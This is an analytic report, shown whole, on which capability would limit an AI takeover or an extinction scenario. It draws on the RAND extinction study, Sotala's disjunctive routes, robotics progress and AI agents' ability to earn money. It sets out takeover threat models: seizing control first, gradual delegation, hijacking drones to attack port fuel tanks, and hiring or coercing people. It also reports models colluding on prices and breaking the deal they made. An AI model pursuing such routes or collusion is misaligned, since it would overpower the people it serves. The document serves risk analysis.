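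The four requirements are not equally well supported. One of them, the objective of causing extinction, is not a capability, and an AI system might not need it. Barrett and Baum recount an argument by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that even a goal like playing chess well could be dangerous, because a powerful system might hoard the world's resources to play better. People could then die even though no human or machine aimed at extinction. Vermeer's team has a good answer for the three methods it examined, since each would take deliberate effort to carry through, but that answer doesn't extend to other methods.

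The fourth requirement does not apply equally to all three scenarios. Vermeer justifies it on the grounds that an AI system would have to take further action after society began to collapse. This makes sense for a pandemic that leaves isolated survivors. But for geoengineering, The Sociable lists only three minimum capabilities from the report: organizing large-scale manufacturing, concealing what is going on, and having the objective. A system whose damage continued after it stopped running would not need to keep running after its maintainers were gone.

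Examining the methods separately may also make each threshold look higher than it is. The report acknowledges that a capable adversary might combine several methods, and a method that falls short alone could be enough alongside another.

### The reply: control first, extinction later

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, replied that the study had the order of events wrong. It argues that conquerors usually take over a country by showing enough strength to make resistance pointless, rather than by killing everyone in it. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and after which the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. Once an AI system was in control, the Observatory argues, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

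The change of order makes the four requirements much weaker obstacles. An AI system that already governs doesn't have to hide its actions from the authorities, and it can order or pay people to build the machines that will later replace them. To kill everyone and survive, it must still be able to run without people, but it no longer needs this ability at the start.

The argument doesn't explain how the system gains control in the first place. The Dutch surrender shows that taking control requires killing far fewer people than extinction does, but the invading army already had overwhelming force and could bomb other cities. An AI system would need comparable force or some other way to make people obey. The Observatory suggests manipulating the media, stealing money and hiring people, but each of these is also a component with a threshold that somebody would have to estimate.

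One of the Observatory's complaints seems mistaken. The Observatory objects that the team required capable robots for the pathogen scenario and overlooked hiring people, but according to The Sociable, the report allows for either robots or human assistance.

Vermeer's team makes a reasonable case that it would be very hard for an AI system attacking from outside to kill every human quickly. The study does not establish that a takeover would be equally hard, and Vermeer doesn't claim that it does. Readers who treat the four requirements for extinction as requirements for losing control are mistaken. RAND itself treated loss of control as a separate subject less than three months later. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines it in a way that doesn't require anyone to die.

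### Other routes

Even a sound argument that one route to takeover needs a capability leaves the other routes open. Luuk himself describes a route through new physical technology, which slow experiments block, and two that largely avoid this problem. In one, a system capable of causing a catastrophe already exists and only a narrow authorization procedure guards it. In the other, all the decisive steps are digital, so experiments are quick.

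Kaj Sotala has listed many of the alternatives. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) lists four ways for AI systems to gain a decisive advantage over people, and points out that they can occur together. For example, a system that had gradually accumulated power might later find a way to become far more powerful. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018), a summary of his later research, criticizes the habit of discussing only one story, in which an AI system becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world.

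He disputes each part of that story. A system need not be superintelligent if it has the particular abilities a takeover requires, which he calls crucial capabilities, such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation. How capable it must be in each depends on the defenses it faces. A system also doesn't have to escape. Its owners might release it or put it in charge of a company because of competition, criminal aims, moral conviction, desperation or confidence that it is safe. Or it might remain officially confined while people follow all its advice, because the advice has never been wrong and nobody wants to risk their job by ignoring it.

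Sotala also argues that an AI system competing with others may attempt a takeover despite poor odds, because its odds will be worse once a rival has moved. It may therefore act without a capability that would make success likely. Even if the takeover fails, the attempt could still cause a catastrophe, which Sotala defines as at least ten million deaths.

This disagreement over routes also partly explains the disagreement over probabilities. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who breaks the risk from power-seeking AI into six conditions that must all hold, with the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who lists several conditions, any one of which would be enough for disaster. Long lists of necessary conditions tend to produce low probabilities, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, calls the misuse of such lists the multiple-stage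 fallacy. According to an explanation quoted in *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, people don't revise their estimates enough after assuming that the earlier stages have happened, and they often forget that there may be other ways to reach a stage.

### Could one exceptional ability be enough?

A more radical objection is that an AI system could use one outstanding ability to obtain all the others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence*, listed six abilities that would be especially useful for gaining control of the world. A reading-group guide to the book, *Superintelligence 8*, summarizes them:

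- improving its own intelligence
- strategy, meaning the pursuit of distant goals against opposition
- social manipulation
- hacking
- technological research
- economic productivity

Many of these capabilities can produce others. A participant in *Superintelligence 8* gave some examples. A system extremely good at manipulation could persuade human researchers to improve it. A system with plenty of money and ordinary social skills could probably hire them, and it could get the money by hacking or running businesses. A system good at technological research could sell its inventions. If these exchanges work, weakness in one ability does little to limit a system, because it can buy or build what it lacks.

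But the exceptional ability would have to be very strong. Bostrom calls an ability a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of the world. An AI system that manipulates people better than any advertising agency does not come close to that. Some abilities may also have a limit. For example, many people will not read even the most persuasive message, and others will have strong reasons to refuse.

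Each exchange also needs people to cooperate. Another participant in the reading group imagined an AI system that won a large share of the world's wealth by trading stocks. A third replied that governments would close the stock markets rather than tolerate such dominance. Money has value only while other people accept it, and a system that acquires it more suddenly attracts more attention.

The guide also quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objected to the assumption that greater intelligence always brings greater power. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans power over the other animals. Davis answered that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. He suggested that a supercomputer might be to humans as an elephant is to a mouse.

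A single capability could therefore be enough, but only if it is strong enough for an AI to use it to gain the others before people stop it. Anyone who relies on this argument should specify how the AI would gain them and estimate how long that would take. To claim that a missing capability is decisive, one should explain why the AI couldn't gain it in any of these ways.

### When many routes share the same hard step

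Additional routes to takeover raise the chance of success less if they all depend on the same difficult step. Suppose each route consists of two steps with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, so any single route has a 5% chance of working. If the routes are fully independent, the chance that at least one works is 14% with three routes and 64% with 20. But if the difficult step is the same in every route, the chance is 9% with three routes and cannot rise above 10% however many are added.

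The defender of a bottleneck claim can therefore accept that there are many routes to takeover and reply that they all require the same missing capability. Sotala's examples give this reply some support. In his "classic takeover", an AI system escapes and acquires "sufficient influence and resources in secret" before it strikes. This involves funding, concealment, months of planning and perhaps physical work. An AI that escaped by manipulating people instead of hacking would still need all of these.

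The reply is weaker against routes through voluntary delegation. In Sotala's "gradual takeover", companies and governments hand over one function after another because the AI systems do the work well. The systems don't have to deceive anyone or escape, so the hard steps of the classic story are unnecessary. In both stories people fail to intervene in time, but that is a fact about society rather than a skill of the AI system.

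To settle whether a given scenario has a bottleneck, analysts have to write out each route in full and look for components that appear in all of them. Governments and companies can also create a bottleneck by adding a component to every route. In Luuk's digital simulation, adding ten steps that required slow authorization cut a highly intelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. But if one cloud company or country doesn't require such authorization, a capable system would take the route through that company or country.

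### How the answer depends on the end state and the route

The binding component can change even if the AI system stays the same. The table lists plausible binding components for three end states. In the middle column, the AI system starts outside human institutions, for example on stolen servers. In the last column, people have already put it in charge of important work. The entries are judgments about typical scenarios, so a particular scenario could differ.

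| End state | From outside institutions | From within, after people have handed over authority |
|---|---|---|
| Seizing control | Holding to a plan while people try to stop it | No major skill; the limit is how much authority people hand over |
| Keeping control | Getting physical work done despite widespread opposition | Holding to a plan while people try to take authority back |
| Extinction, with the AI system still running | Doing all essential physical work without people | The same, but with years to prepare using human labor |

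A system on stolen servers faces opposition as soon as somebody notices it. If it seizes control, the engineers and truck drivers it depends on may refuse to work. A system that runs a power company with the owners' approval doesn't have that problem at first, because the staff come to work as usual. It meets serious resistance only when people decide to take back the control they gave it, so its ability to anticipate and outlast them matters most then.

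The two routes in the bottom row face the same final obstacle, because a system that kills everyone and continues to run must be able to do without human labor. They differ in preparation time, because a system working from outside would have to prepare in secret or while fighting, whereas one working from within could openly commission the necessary factories as ordinary investments.

Two people who agree about AI can therefore still disagree about the bottleneck. One may be thinking of the bottom row and answer "physical action", while the other is thinking of the top right corner and answers that no capability is missing.

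### What a well-formed claim contains

Many claims about catastrophe are too vague to check. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes a lack of step-by-step accounts of how AI could get from its present abilities to a catastrophic threat. Many claims that a catastrophe can't happen yet are also too vague. For example, "AI can't take over because it has no hands" could be true of one scenario and false of another. Seven details make such a claim testable. The example in the table is invented and builds on RAND's requirement that an AI system survive without human maintainers.

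| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Scenario | An AI system on stolen servers attacks without the help of any government |
| End state | Every human being is dead and the system is still running five years later |
| Date | Any attack before 2032 |
| Threshold | Machines can keep one data center and its power supply working for five years, including making spare parts |
| Evidence | No power station or chip factory has run for even a month without human labor |
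| Substitutes considered | Stored parts, forced labor, and waiting until after control is secure |
| What would refute it | A data center and its suppliers pass a five-year test without workers, or somebody describes a workable route that avoids the need for one |

The evidence for a bottleneck claim has to concern the same thing as its threshold. Here the two don't quite match. Nobody has run a chip factory without workers for a month, but that may only mean that nobody has had a reason to try. Better evidence would be particular repairs that machines attempted and could not complete.

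Substitutes deserve the most effort because they are the most common reason bottleneck claims fail. A system that has killed everyone can't use forced labor, but a large enough store of spare parts might last five years. If it did, the system would reach the end state without meeting the threshold, and the claim would be false even though machines still couldn't make a chip. The author would then have to choose a longer period or show that no realistic store would be large enough.

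## Is physical action the binding capability?

The computers that run AI systems need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and people still do most of the work of providing these. An AI system that got rid of people would have to do this work itself, whereas one that only took control might let people keep doing it. Whether physical action limits a takeover therefore depends on how much of the work robots can do and whether people would keep doing the rest.

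### Cotra's argument and the limit she puts on it

In a January 2026 essay, Cotra proposed that forecasters use self-sufficient AI as a milestone in place of artificial general intelligence, a term she finds too vague. Her definition requires that the AI systems be able to survive without people and keep making copies of themselves indefinitely.

This is a demanding standard. Just to stay switched on, the systems would have to direct robots that repair buildings and power equipment. They could make extra copies for a while by compressing themselves into smaller models that fit on the same hardware. To make more after that, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations. Over longer periods they would need substitutes for materials that ran out, and protection against events such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra says today's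 systems clearly can't do all this.

Until they can, she argues, AI systems that killed everyone would destroy themselves too. AI Impacts, a research group, made the same argument earlier.

To be self-sufficient, AI systems need machines in the right places as well as the ability to do the work. An AI system might know how to run a power station, but people would still run it if nobody had installed the robots. Cotra expects this gap between ability and installation to last no more than a couple of years in the AI industry, because AI companies and chipmakers will race to automate their own production.

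Her argument applies to extinction, but she considers it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control while people still did key physical tasks. The systems might also manipulate or coerce people into building what the systems needed to become self-sufficient later. The research agenda *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* credits her with the claim that any durable takeover requires self-sufficiency. That claim goes beyond her essay, and it would follow from her argument only if the people a system relied on were bound to stop working for it eventually.

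### What Cotra and Lee expect

In the Asterisk debate, Cotra said that self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, who has reported on delivery robots and self-driving cars for years, thinks 20 years is the earliest plausible date and gives it less than a 10% chance of arriving by then. His median forecast is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never arrives.

Cotra and Lee are closer on a weaker milestone. Cotra asked about an AI population sustained by people who do unskilled physical work, wearing cameras and earpieces so that an AI system can tell them what to do. Lee thinks this will be possible in principle a decade or more before robots can do everything people can at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people would refuse to live that way. A takeover short of extinction may therefore not require such robots.

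### Brains or bodies?

Cotra and Lee agree that companies already make humanoid robots and that these robots are not very useful yet. Cotra suspects the main reason is weak control software, while Lee puts more weight on the hardware. The difference matters for forecasts because a company can send better software to every robot it has sold, but it has to build better bodies one at a time.

Lee's main example is the hand. Robots can dance, but they have trouble picking something up without crushing it. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* reports that an average man can lift about 20 kg with each hand, compared with 9 kg for the hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 and 4 kg for the Shadow hand, which its makers market as the most advanced five-fingered hand. A human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors, while two robot hands cited in the article have 17 and 94 touch sensors. Asterisk's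 interviewer recalled an argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that engineers lack even the sensors to record the touch data a robot could learn from. Others reply that different sensors could compensate, just as self-driving cars use lidar and radar because their cameras are worse than human eyes.

Remote control can separate the two explanations. If a person steering a robot from a distance can do a task, the robot's body is good enough for it, and an AI system that fails with the same body has a control problem. A commenter on the Inference Magazine article argued similarly that people learn to operate an unfamiliar robot within hours, so a superhuman AI system should do at least as well.

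The usual way of training robots produces a lot of this evidence, because a person first steers the robot through the task hundreds of times and a model then learns from the recordings. The roboticist Benjie Holson devised a set of challenges for humanoid robots, including turning a key in a lock and spreading peanut butter, that he thought would require a sense of force. As he explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the company Physical Intelligence did both with cameras alone. He says he "wildly underestimated" what simple hardware could do. But *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, reports that the company's average success rate across its attempts at such challenges was only about 52%. Touch sensors might raise that figure, so hardware may still be part of the limitation.

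Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found a similar gap with robot dogs. After some practice, people could steer the dogs through tasks that Claude still couldn't do. Claude had improved a lot at the other tasks even though Anthropic had made no special effort to teach it robotics.

"Brains" also covers two different skills. In tests that Anthropic described in July 2026, language models mostly failed when they had to move a robot's joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a separate network trained to coordinate the joints. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports a similar result from an October 2026 simulation contest. Four leading general-purpose models beat specialized robot software at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to it at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognized a cooking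 pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it until the testers told the model to hold the handles.

This evidence mostly favors Cotra's diagnosis. Control is often what fails, and it is improving quickly. Kai Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes how an OpenAI employee connected the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm, gave it paintbrushes and got a good painting of the Golden Gate Bridge after five attempts.

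Robots' poor dexterity remains the best evidence for Lee's view. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports results that Google DeepMind published in July 2026 for its previous robot model. A robot with five-fingered hands screwed in a light bulb 36% of the time and tied a trash bag 44% of the time. A different robot with simple two-fingered grippers managed precise insertions 89.6% of the time. But Lee also points out that if robots were cheap and reliable enough, people could redesign machines with bigger knobs, and clumsy robots could still do most jobs.

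### What robots can do, task by task

In February 2026 Rivière and Denain rated the best available robot at each of 14 tasks. They left out the ordinary factory robots that repeat a programmed movement.

| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the lab | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
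| Validated in the lab | Sorting packages on a conveyor belt; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Picking and placing varied warehouse items; inspecting things underwater |

Robots do best where small errors are harmless or where people can arrange the surroundings to suit them. A robot can be 10 cm off when it crosses a room but not when it picks up a glass. Of the 11 tasks that mainly involve handling objects, only warehouse picking had reached commercial use.

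Rivière and Denain conclude that the main obstacle is transfer, the ability to handle objects and places not in the training data. They consider speed a smaller problem. Robots typically take three to ten times as long as a person, but they can work 20 hours a day.

Parts of the AI supply chain are already more automated than the table suggests. Thousands of driverless trucks haul ore at remote mines, and the battery maker CATL claims that its humanoid robots plug connectors into battery packs with 99% reliability. But none of the 14 tasks is a repair. The task closest to maintaining a data center is connecting the cables inside a PC, and by February no robot had attempted the whole task.

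Robotics has advanced quickly since then. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five benchmarks. In November it reported the share of their tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time, which rose from 17% to 25% in a year and then to 43% in the following three months. General-purpose language models now hold the top two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of every system designed only for robots. Playground sells robot evaluations, so it benefits from interest in them, but it also reports that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. An 80% success rate is also far too low for work where one mistake can wreck the equipment.

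Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tests how well language models carry a skill into a new setting after very little practice. The models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practiced a task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. The test doesn't measure how a model would handle an unfamiliar type of task, because the models practice every type beforehand. A simulated robot also has no motors to wear out, and because the simulator reproduces friction and soft materials imperfectly, even a high score couldn't show how well a model would cope with them.

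The best-known trial in a real factory involved Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada announced in November in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). This vision-language-action model turns camera images and written instructions into movements. At Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked loose metal brackets and sorted them into containers with a 96% success rate, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a Chinese account of the launch, reports gains over the earlier model in laboratory tests, including a rise in success from 0% to 93% at closing a toolbox and from 0% to 52% at sweeping debris into a dustpan.

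The factory result covers one narrow job. 宋 (2026) notes in another Chinese report, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, that Google did not disclose the number of trials, their length or the speed of the production line. The robot's manufacturer said that a few weeks of more training had greatly improved performance, and that performance fell only slightly on the real line. The trial is therefore good evidence that a robot can learn a factory job in weeks, but not that it could take over a different job the next day. If the remaining 4% is the error rate for each bracket, the robot would fill a container of 20 without a mistake only 44% of the time, and somebody would have to find and correct the errors.

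### Data as the limit on handling objects

According to *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, Epoch AI found that the largest models for handling objects are trained with about 1% of the computing power used for leading AI models in other fields. A shortage of data seems to be holding them back, since far more computing power is available. Language models could learn from an enormous stock of existing text, but nobody had been recording the forces and movements involved in tasks like fixing a pump.

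Inference Magazine argues that in forecasts where AI systems first automate AI research and then solve robotics, progress on the second step would be slower to test. A computer in a data center can check whether a new method makes a better AI researcher, but checking whether it makes a better robot takes trials with real machines, which are slow and sometimes break things.

The shortage of training data may not last. Every working robot can record data, so selling more robots would help improve them. Simulation also helps, and Google used its Gemini 4 Argon model to generate simulated training data from real scenes. The success of general-purpose models in Playground's ranking also suggests that robots can get part of the missing skill from systems that learned it elsewhere. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, September 2026) compares a robot model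 that Google released in 2023 to GPT-3, the 2020 language model that first showed broad abilities. Language models took five years to get from GPT-3 to capable coding agents, so at the same pace robots would reach a similar stage in 2028. Lee's strongest doubts are about manufacturing and upkeep, and the analogy provides little evidence about either.

### Repair and mass production

A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. Lee regards this gap in durability and running costs as a separate problem from skill, and there is little evidence on it. In the longest unattended run that Rivière and Denain describe, a robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours. Another company ran cleaning robots in eight-hour shifts for over six months, but people had to take control remotely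 in many unusual situations.

Better hardware also takes time to test. A British government program is paying for artificial muscles and electronic skin. A very capable AI system could suggest where to put the sensors in the skin, but Inference Magazine argues that simulation is a poor substitute for testing how the material holds up after a month of heavy use.

Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years after a good prototype to build between 100 million and a billion robots. Cotra put current production at thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids. Suppose companies make 10,000 in the first year and double their output every year. If the robots never wear out, the total passes one million in year 7, 100 million in year 14 and a billion in year 17. The last two dates fall within Lee's range. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how many robots the AI systems need.

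While production is doubling, durability changes these dates less than one might expect. If each robot lasted only a week, the number of working robots would reach 100 million in year 20 instead of year 14. The bigger problem is that hardly anyone would buy such robots, so production would probably never double that many times.

The production figure also counts robots without measuring what they do. Prices range from $13,500 for a Unitree G1 to $130,000 for a humanoid from the company Figure, and the cheaper robot can't do every job the more expensive one can.

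Lee supports his caution with two precedents. Six years before the debate, he saw Starship's sidewalk delivery robots at a university and expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though Lee thinks they needed no major breakthrough. He suspects that a mix of maintenance costs, engineering work and low profits slowed their spread. The second precedent is Waymo, whose self-driving software handled 99% of situations correctly about ten years ago. Nobody could predict how long the company would take to reach 99.99%, which required cutting errors by a factor of 100.

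The Starship precedent is weaker than the Waymo one as an argument about takeover because it shows how fast robots spread when each one has to earn a profit. Automating chip production could be far more profitable than delivering food, and an AI system preparing to do without people might accept a loss. Waymo's experience is about the last few failures, which a self-sufficient system would have to eliminate or repair regardless of its finances.

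Lee also expects people and robots to keep working together for a long time. It is usually cheaper to buy a simple fixed robot that does 90% of a job and pay a person to bring it the parts. Current warehouses fit this description. Boston Dynamics' Stretch seems to unload heavy boxes from containers faster than people do, but an employee has to bring the robot to the right place. Amazon's Vulcan calls a person when it meets an item it can't handle.

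### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Even with perfect robots, an AI would still have to know what to do with them. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things that no textbook contains, such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. An AI that lacked this tacit knowledge would seem to be failing at physical action, but better robots would not fix the problem.

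Cotra answers that chipmakers will have trained AI systems on this work before any such disappearance, because automating it is profitable. She adds that more intelligent systems could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and learn from their mistakes.

Lee doubts that automation would be so profitable. He suspects that chip factories have already automated most of their routine work, and that people remain mainly to fix the machines. Cotra replies that the profit would come from opening more factories, since the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC already struggles to meet demand from AI companies. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but thinks they may not be getting built because Taiwanese expertise is hard to pass on.

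Cotra's first answer is convincing for the most valuable steps, but less so for the thousands of minor suppliers whose parts the chip factories also need, where automation is less profitable. For these she relies on general-purpose robots that can learn new jobs. Her second answer depends on how long the AI systems would have. Existing chips would keep running for a while after the factories stopped, so there would be some years for trial and error, but not decades.

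### Physical action without new robots

Cotra thinks AI could become self-sufficient without humanoid robots. Superintelligent systems might direct people and machines in biology laboratories to create tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some solution, but thinks finding one could take decades. He compares the human body to a bird. Engineers can build airplanes that outperform birds in some ways, but they can't build something that lands on a branch and uses as little energy as a bird.

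Benchmarks don't settle this disagreement, because it is about how quickly a system far more intelligent than people could invent radically new technology. The biological route would also need people to do the laboratory work at the start, even if it eventually let the AI do without them.

An AI system could also take over machines that already exist. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, warn that a capable attacker might exploit a weakness common to many cars, drones and household robots. In their example, drones and driverless vehicles carry explosives to oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while other vehicles block the highways.

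Hijacking existing machines would let an AI system act physically on a large scale without new robots. But it takes much less skill to destroy a refinery than to keep one running. Hijacked machines could help the system attack or intimidate people, though they would do little to keep its power supply working afterward.

### How many people do the AI systems need?

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees, though nobody has made a careful count. Cotra thinks that millions of robots could eventually bring the number down to thousands. Lee doubts it, because the remaining jobs are scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile supplies something essential, somebody has to be there to do the work that robots can't.

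How many workers robots can replace depends partly on where the jobs are. Suppose 50 million people work at 500,000 sites, 100 at each. If robots take over 99% of the work at every site, one person per site is left, or 500,000 in total. Automating 99.9% brings the number down to 50,000 only if each person can look after ten sites. That might be possible for ten electrical substations in one county, but not for a Chilean mine and a Taiwanese chip factory.

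What an AI system has to achieve with people depends on whether it needs thousands of workers or millions. Five thousand workers are fewer than one person in a million. A system could find that many willing people, or coerce a group of that size, even if nearly everyone else hated it. Cotra says that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, coerced people and willing defectors become a serious concern for takeover scenarios. Fifty million workers are about one person in 160. They would need food, housing, doctors and schools for their children, so a system that depended on them would have to keep much of the ordinary economy going.

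Human workers' power to stop an AI system depends on their skills as well as their numbers. A million laborers would each have little bargaining power if the system could direct any replacement through an earpiece, but a thousand engineers with knowledge nobody else has could stop it by refusing to work. Training AI systems to do the engineers' work would weaken that protection even if the number of human workers stayed the same.

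### Can people take the place of robots?

The most obvious substitute for robots is hiring people through an ordinary company, which takes money. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even AI systems no more capable than people could come to outnumber them and control more resources. The AI systems could use those resources to hire people for the physical work that extra copies can't do.

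An AI system could also persuade people to do physical work for it. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* reports several cases in which people came to believe that an AI system was sentient and tried to carry out what they took to be its wishes. These cases show that some people will act for an AI system without pay, but not that such people would be numerous, skilled or dependable enough to keep a power station running for years.

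An AI system might not need to recruit anyone for much of the physical work. Workers already keep the electricity grid running, and their own homes and hospitals depend on it. To cut power to a hostile system, they would have to know which buildings it was using and disconnect those, or else disconnect everyone. In the early stages of a takeover, the system would benefit from people carrying on as usual, and many people would have to act together to stop it.

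If an AI's goal is control rather than extinction, the binding limit at first is probably human cooperation rather than a lack of robots. Cooperation can disappear much faster than a fleet of robots can. Workers who learn that their employer is an AI may quit, and governments may make it a crime to work for it. A system that relied on people would have to hide its role, keep paying them, or make the consequences of refusing bad enough that they stayed. It would have to keep this up until robots could replace them, which could take a few years on Cotra's forecast or half a century on Lee's.

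## Is sustained funding the binding capability?

An AI system that relies on people has to keep paying them, and it has bills of its own for chips and electricity. The word "funding" covers four quantities here, each with its own threshold:

- a starting sum, enough to open accounts and pay the first bills
- income that covers running costs, month after month
- further income that pays for growth
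- the ability to turn money into computing power

A system can have starting money without an income, an income without growth, or money without access to computing power. A gift of $50,000 doesn't provide continuing income. A shop that earns exactly what its servers cost could run for years and never grow. A system with millions in the bank still needs someone to sell it computing power, and sellers can turn away a customer they can't identify or may have nothing to sell while chips are scarce.

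### What a thousand agents cost

Suppose a scenario needs 1,000 AI agents running all year, at $10 an hour each. A year has 8,760 hours, so the bill is

1,000 × 8,760 × $10 = $87.6 million

To break even, the agents must earn an average of $10 for every hour they run. If only a quarter of them earn money while the rest work on the plan, each earner has to bring in $40 an hour.

The best current model costs more than that. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the average task in Artificial Analysis's test of Claude Fable 5.2 cost $26.54 and took 45 minutes. That is about $35 an hour, or $310 million a year for 1,000 agents running continuously.

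An hourly price can mislead, though, so to see whether an agent makes a profit, one has to compare the cost of a job with the payment for it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly at twice the price per word. An agent in fast mode can therefore cost five times as much per hour, about $177, while each task costs only twice as much.

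These are also retail prices for the strongest model on the market. Using a cheaper model for routine work would cost much less. But nobody knows whether a takeover would need a thousand agents or a million.

An operation needs a surplus to grow. If one with ten agents earns 10% more than its costs each month and reinvests the surplus, it reaches 1,000 agents in about four years. With a surplus of 50%, it takes just under a year. Both figures assume that the operation stays equally profitable as it grows a hundredfold, which few small businesses could do because they run out of customers.

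### Running a shop

In 2025 Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first attempt, which lasted about a month. The model lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling metal cubes far below cost.

Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that the second attempt went better. Newer models ran the shop with better tools, including an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. The shop rarely had a losing week anymore, and the business expanded to New York and London. One of the most useful changes was making the model check prices and delivery times before quoting them. A second AI agent, added as chief executive to impose discipline, helped little. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times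 as often as it refused them.

The shop still depended on people to stock the shelves, approve purchases and correct the agents' bad decisions, including a contract for onions that would have broken a 1958 US law. In one message, the chief executive agent reported revenue of $2,649 toward a quarterly target of $15,000. Even the full $15,000 would have paid for only about 18 days of one Fable 5.2 agent at today's price.

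*Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, cited the shop's failure to turn a profit as evidence that AI systems struggle in messy surroundings. The shop's second phase has made that example out of date, but only for customers who act in good faith. Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters try to outwit the shopkeeper. Futurism reports that the shopkeeper started with $1,000 and went broke by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

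Andon Labs tests the same skill in a simulation where a model can run a business for a year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the model manages stock, prices and suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it, and its score is the money it has left at the end, averaged over five runs. A spring leaderboard reproduced in *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* ranked Claude Sonnet 4.6 first, with $7,204. The model's instructions put the price of its output at $100 per million tokens (word fragments), and a run uses 60 to 100 million of them. If the simulation deducts this charge, the best models covered $6,000 to $10,000 in token charges and still had money left.

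In a later version, three models ran competing vending machines on the same simulated street and could email each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Paying for the thousand agents at $35 an hour would take about 28,000 businesses of that size. Long before there were that many, the machines would be competing mainly with each other.

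### Earning a wage

Freelance work is a larger market than vending machines. The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, from architecture to video animation. The projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours and were worth over $140,000 in total, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and count the AI's work as a success only if it is at least as good.

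The best system succeeded on 2.5% of the projects when the index appeared. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% (Hinchcliffe, *The Looming Labor Cliff*, 2026), while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were at about 21%.

The index doesn't measure profit, so the table gives a rough estimate. The July tests allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project, and most other models up to $50. The table assumes that every model spent its full budget, that clients paid only for successes, and that success was equally likely on cheap and expensive projects. It also assumes that Fable 5.2 had the same budget as Fable 5.

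| Model | Success rate | Fees earned | Cost of the model | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $11,600 | $12,000 | −$400 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $22,100 | $36,000 | −$13,900 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | $57,800 | $36,000 | +$21,800 |

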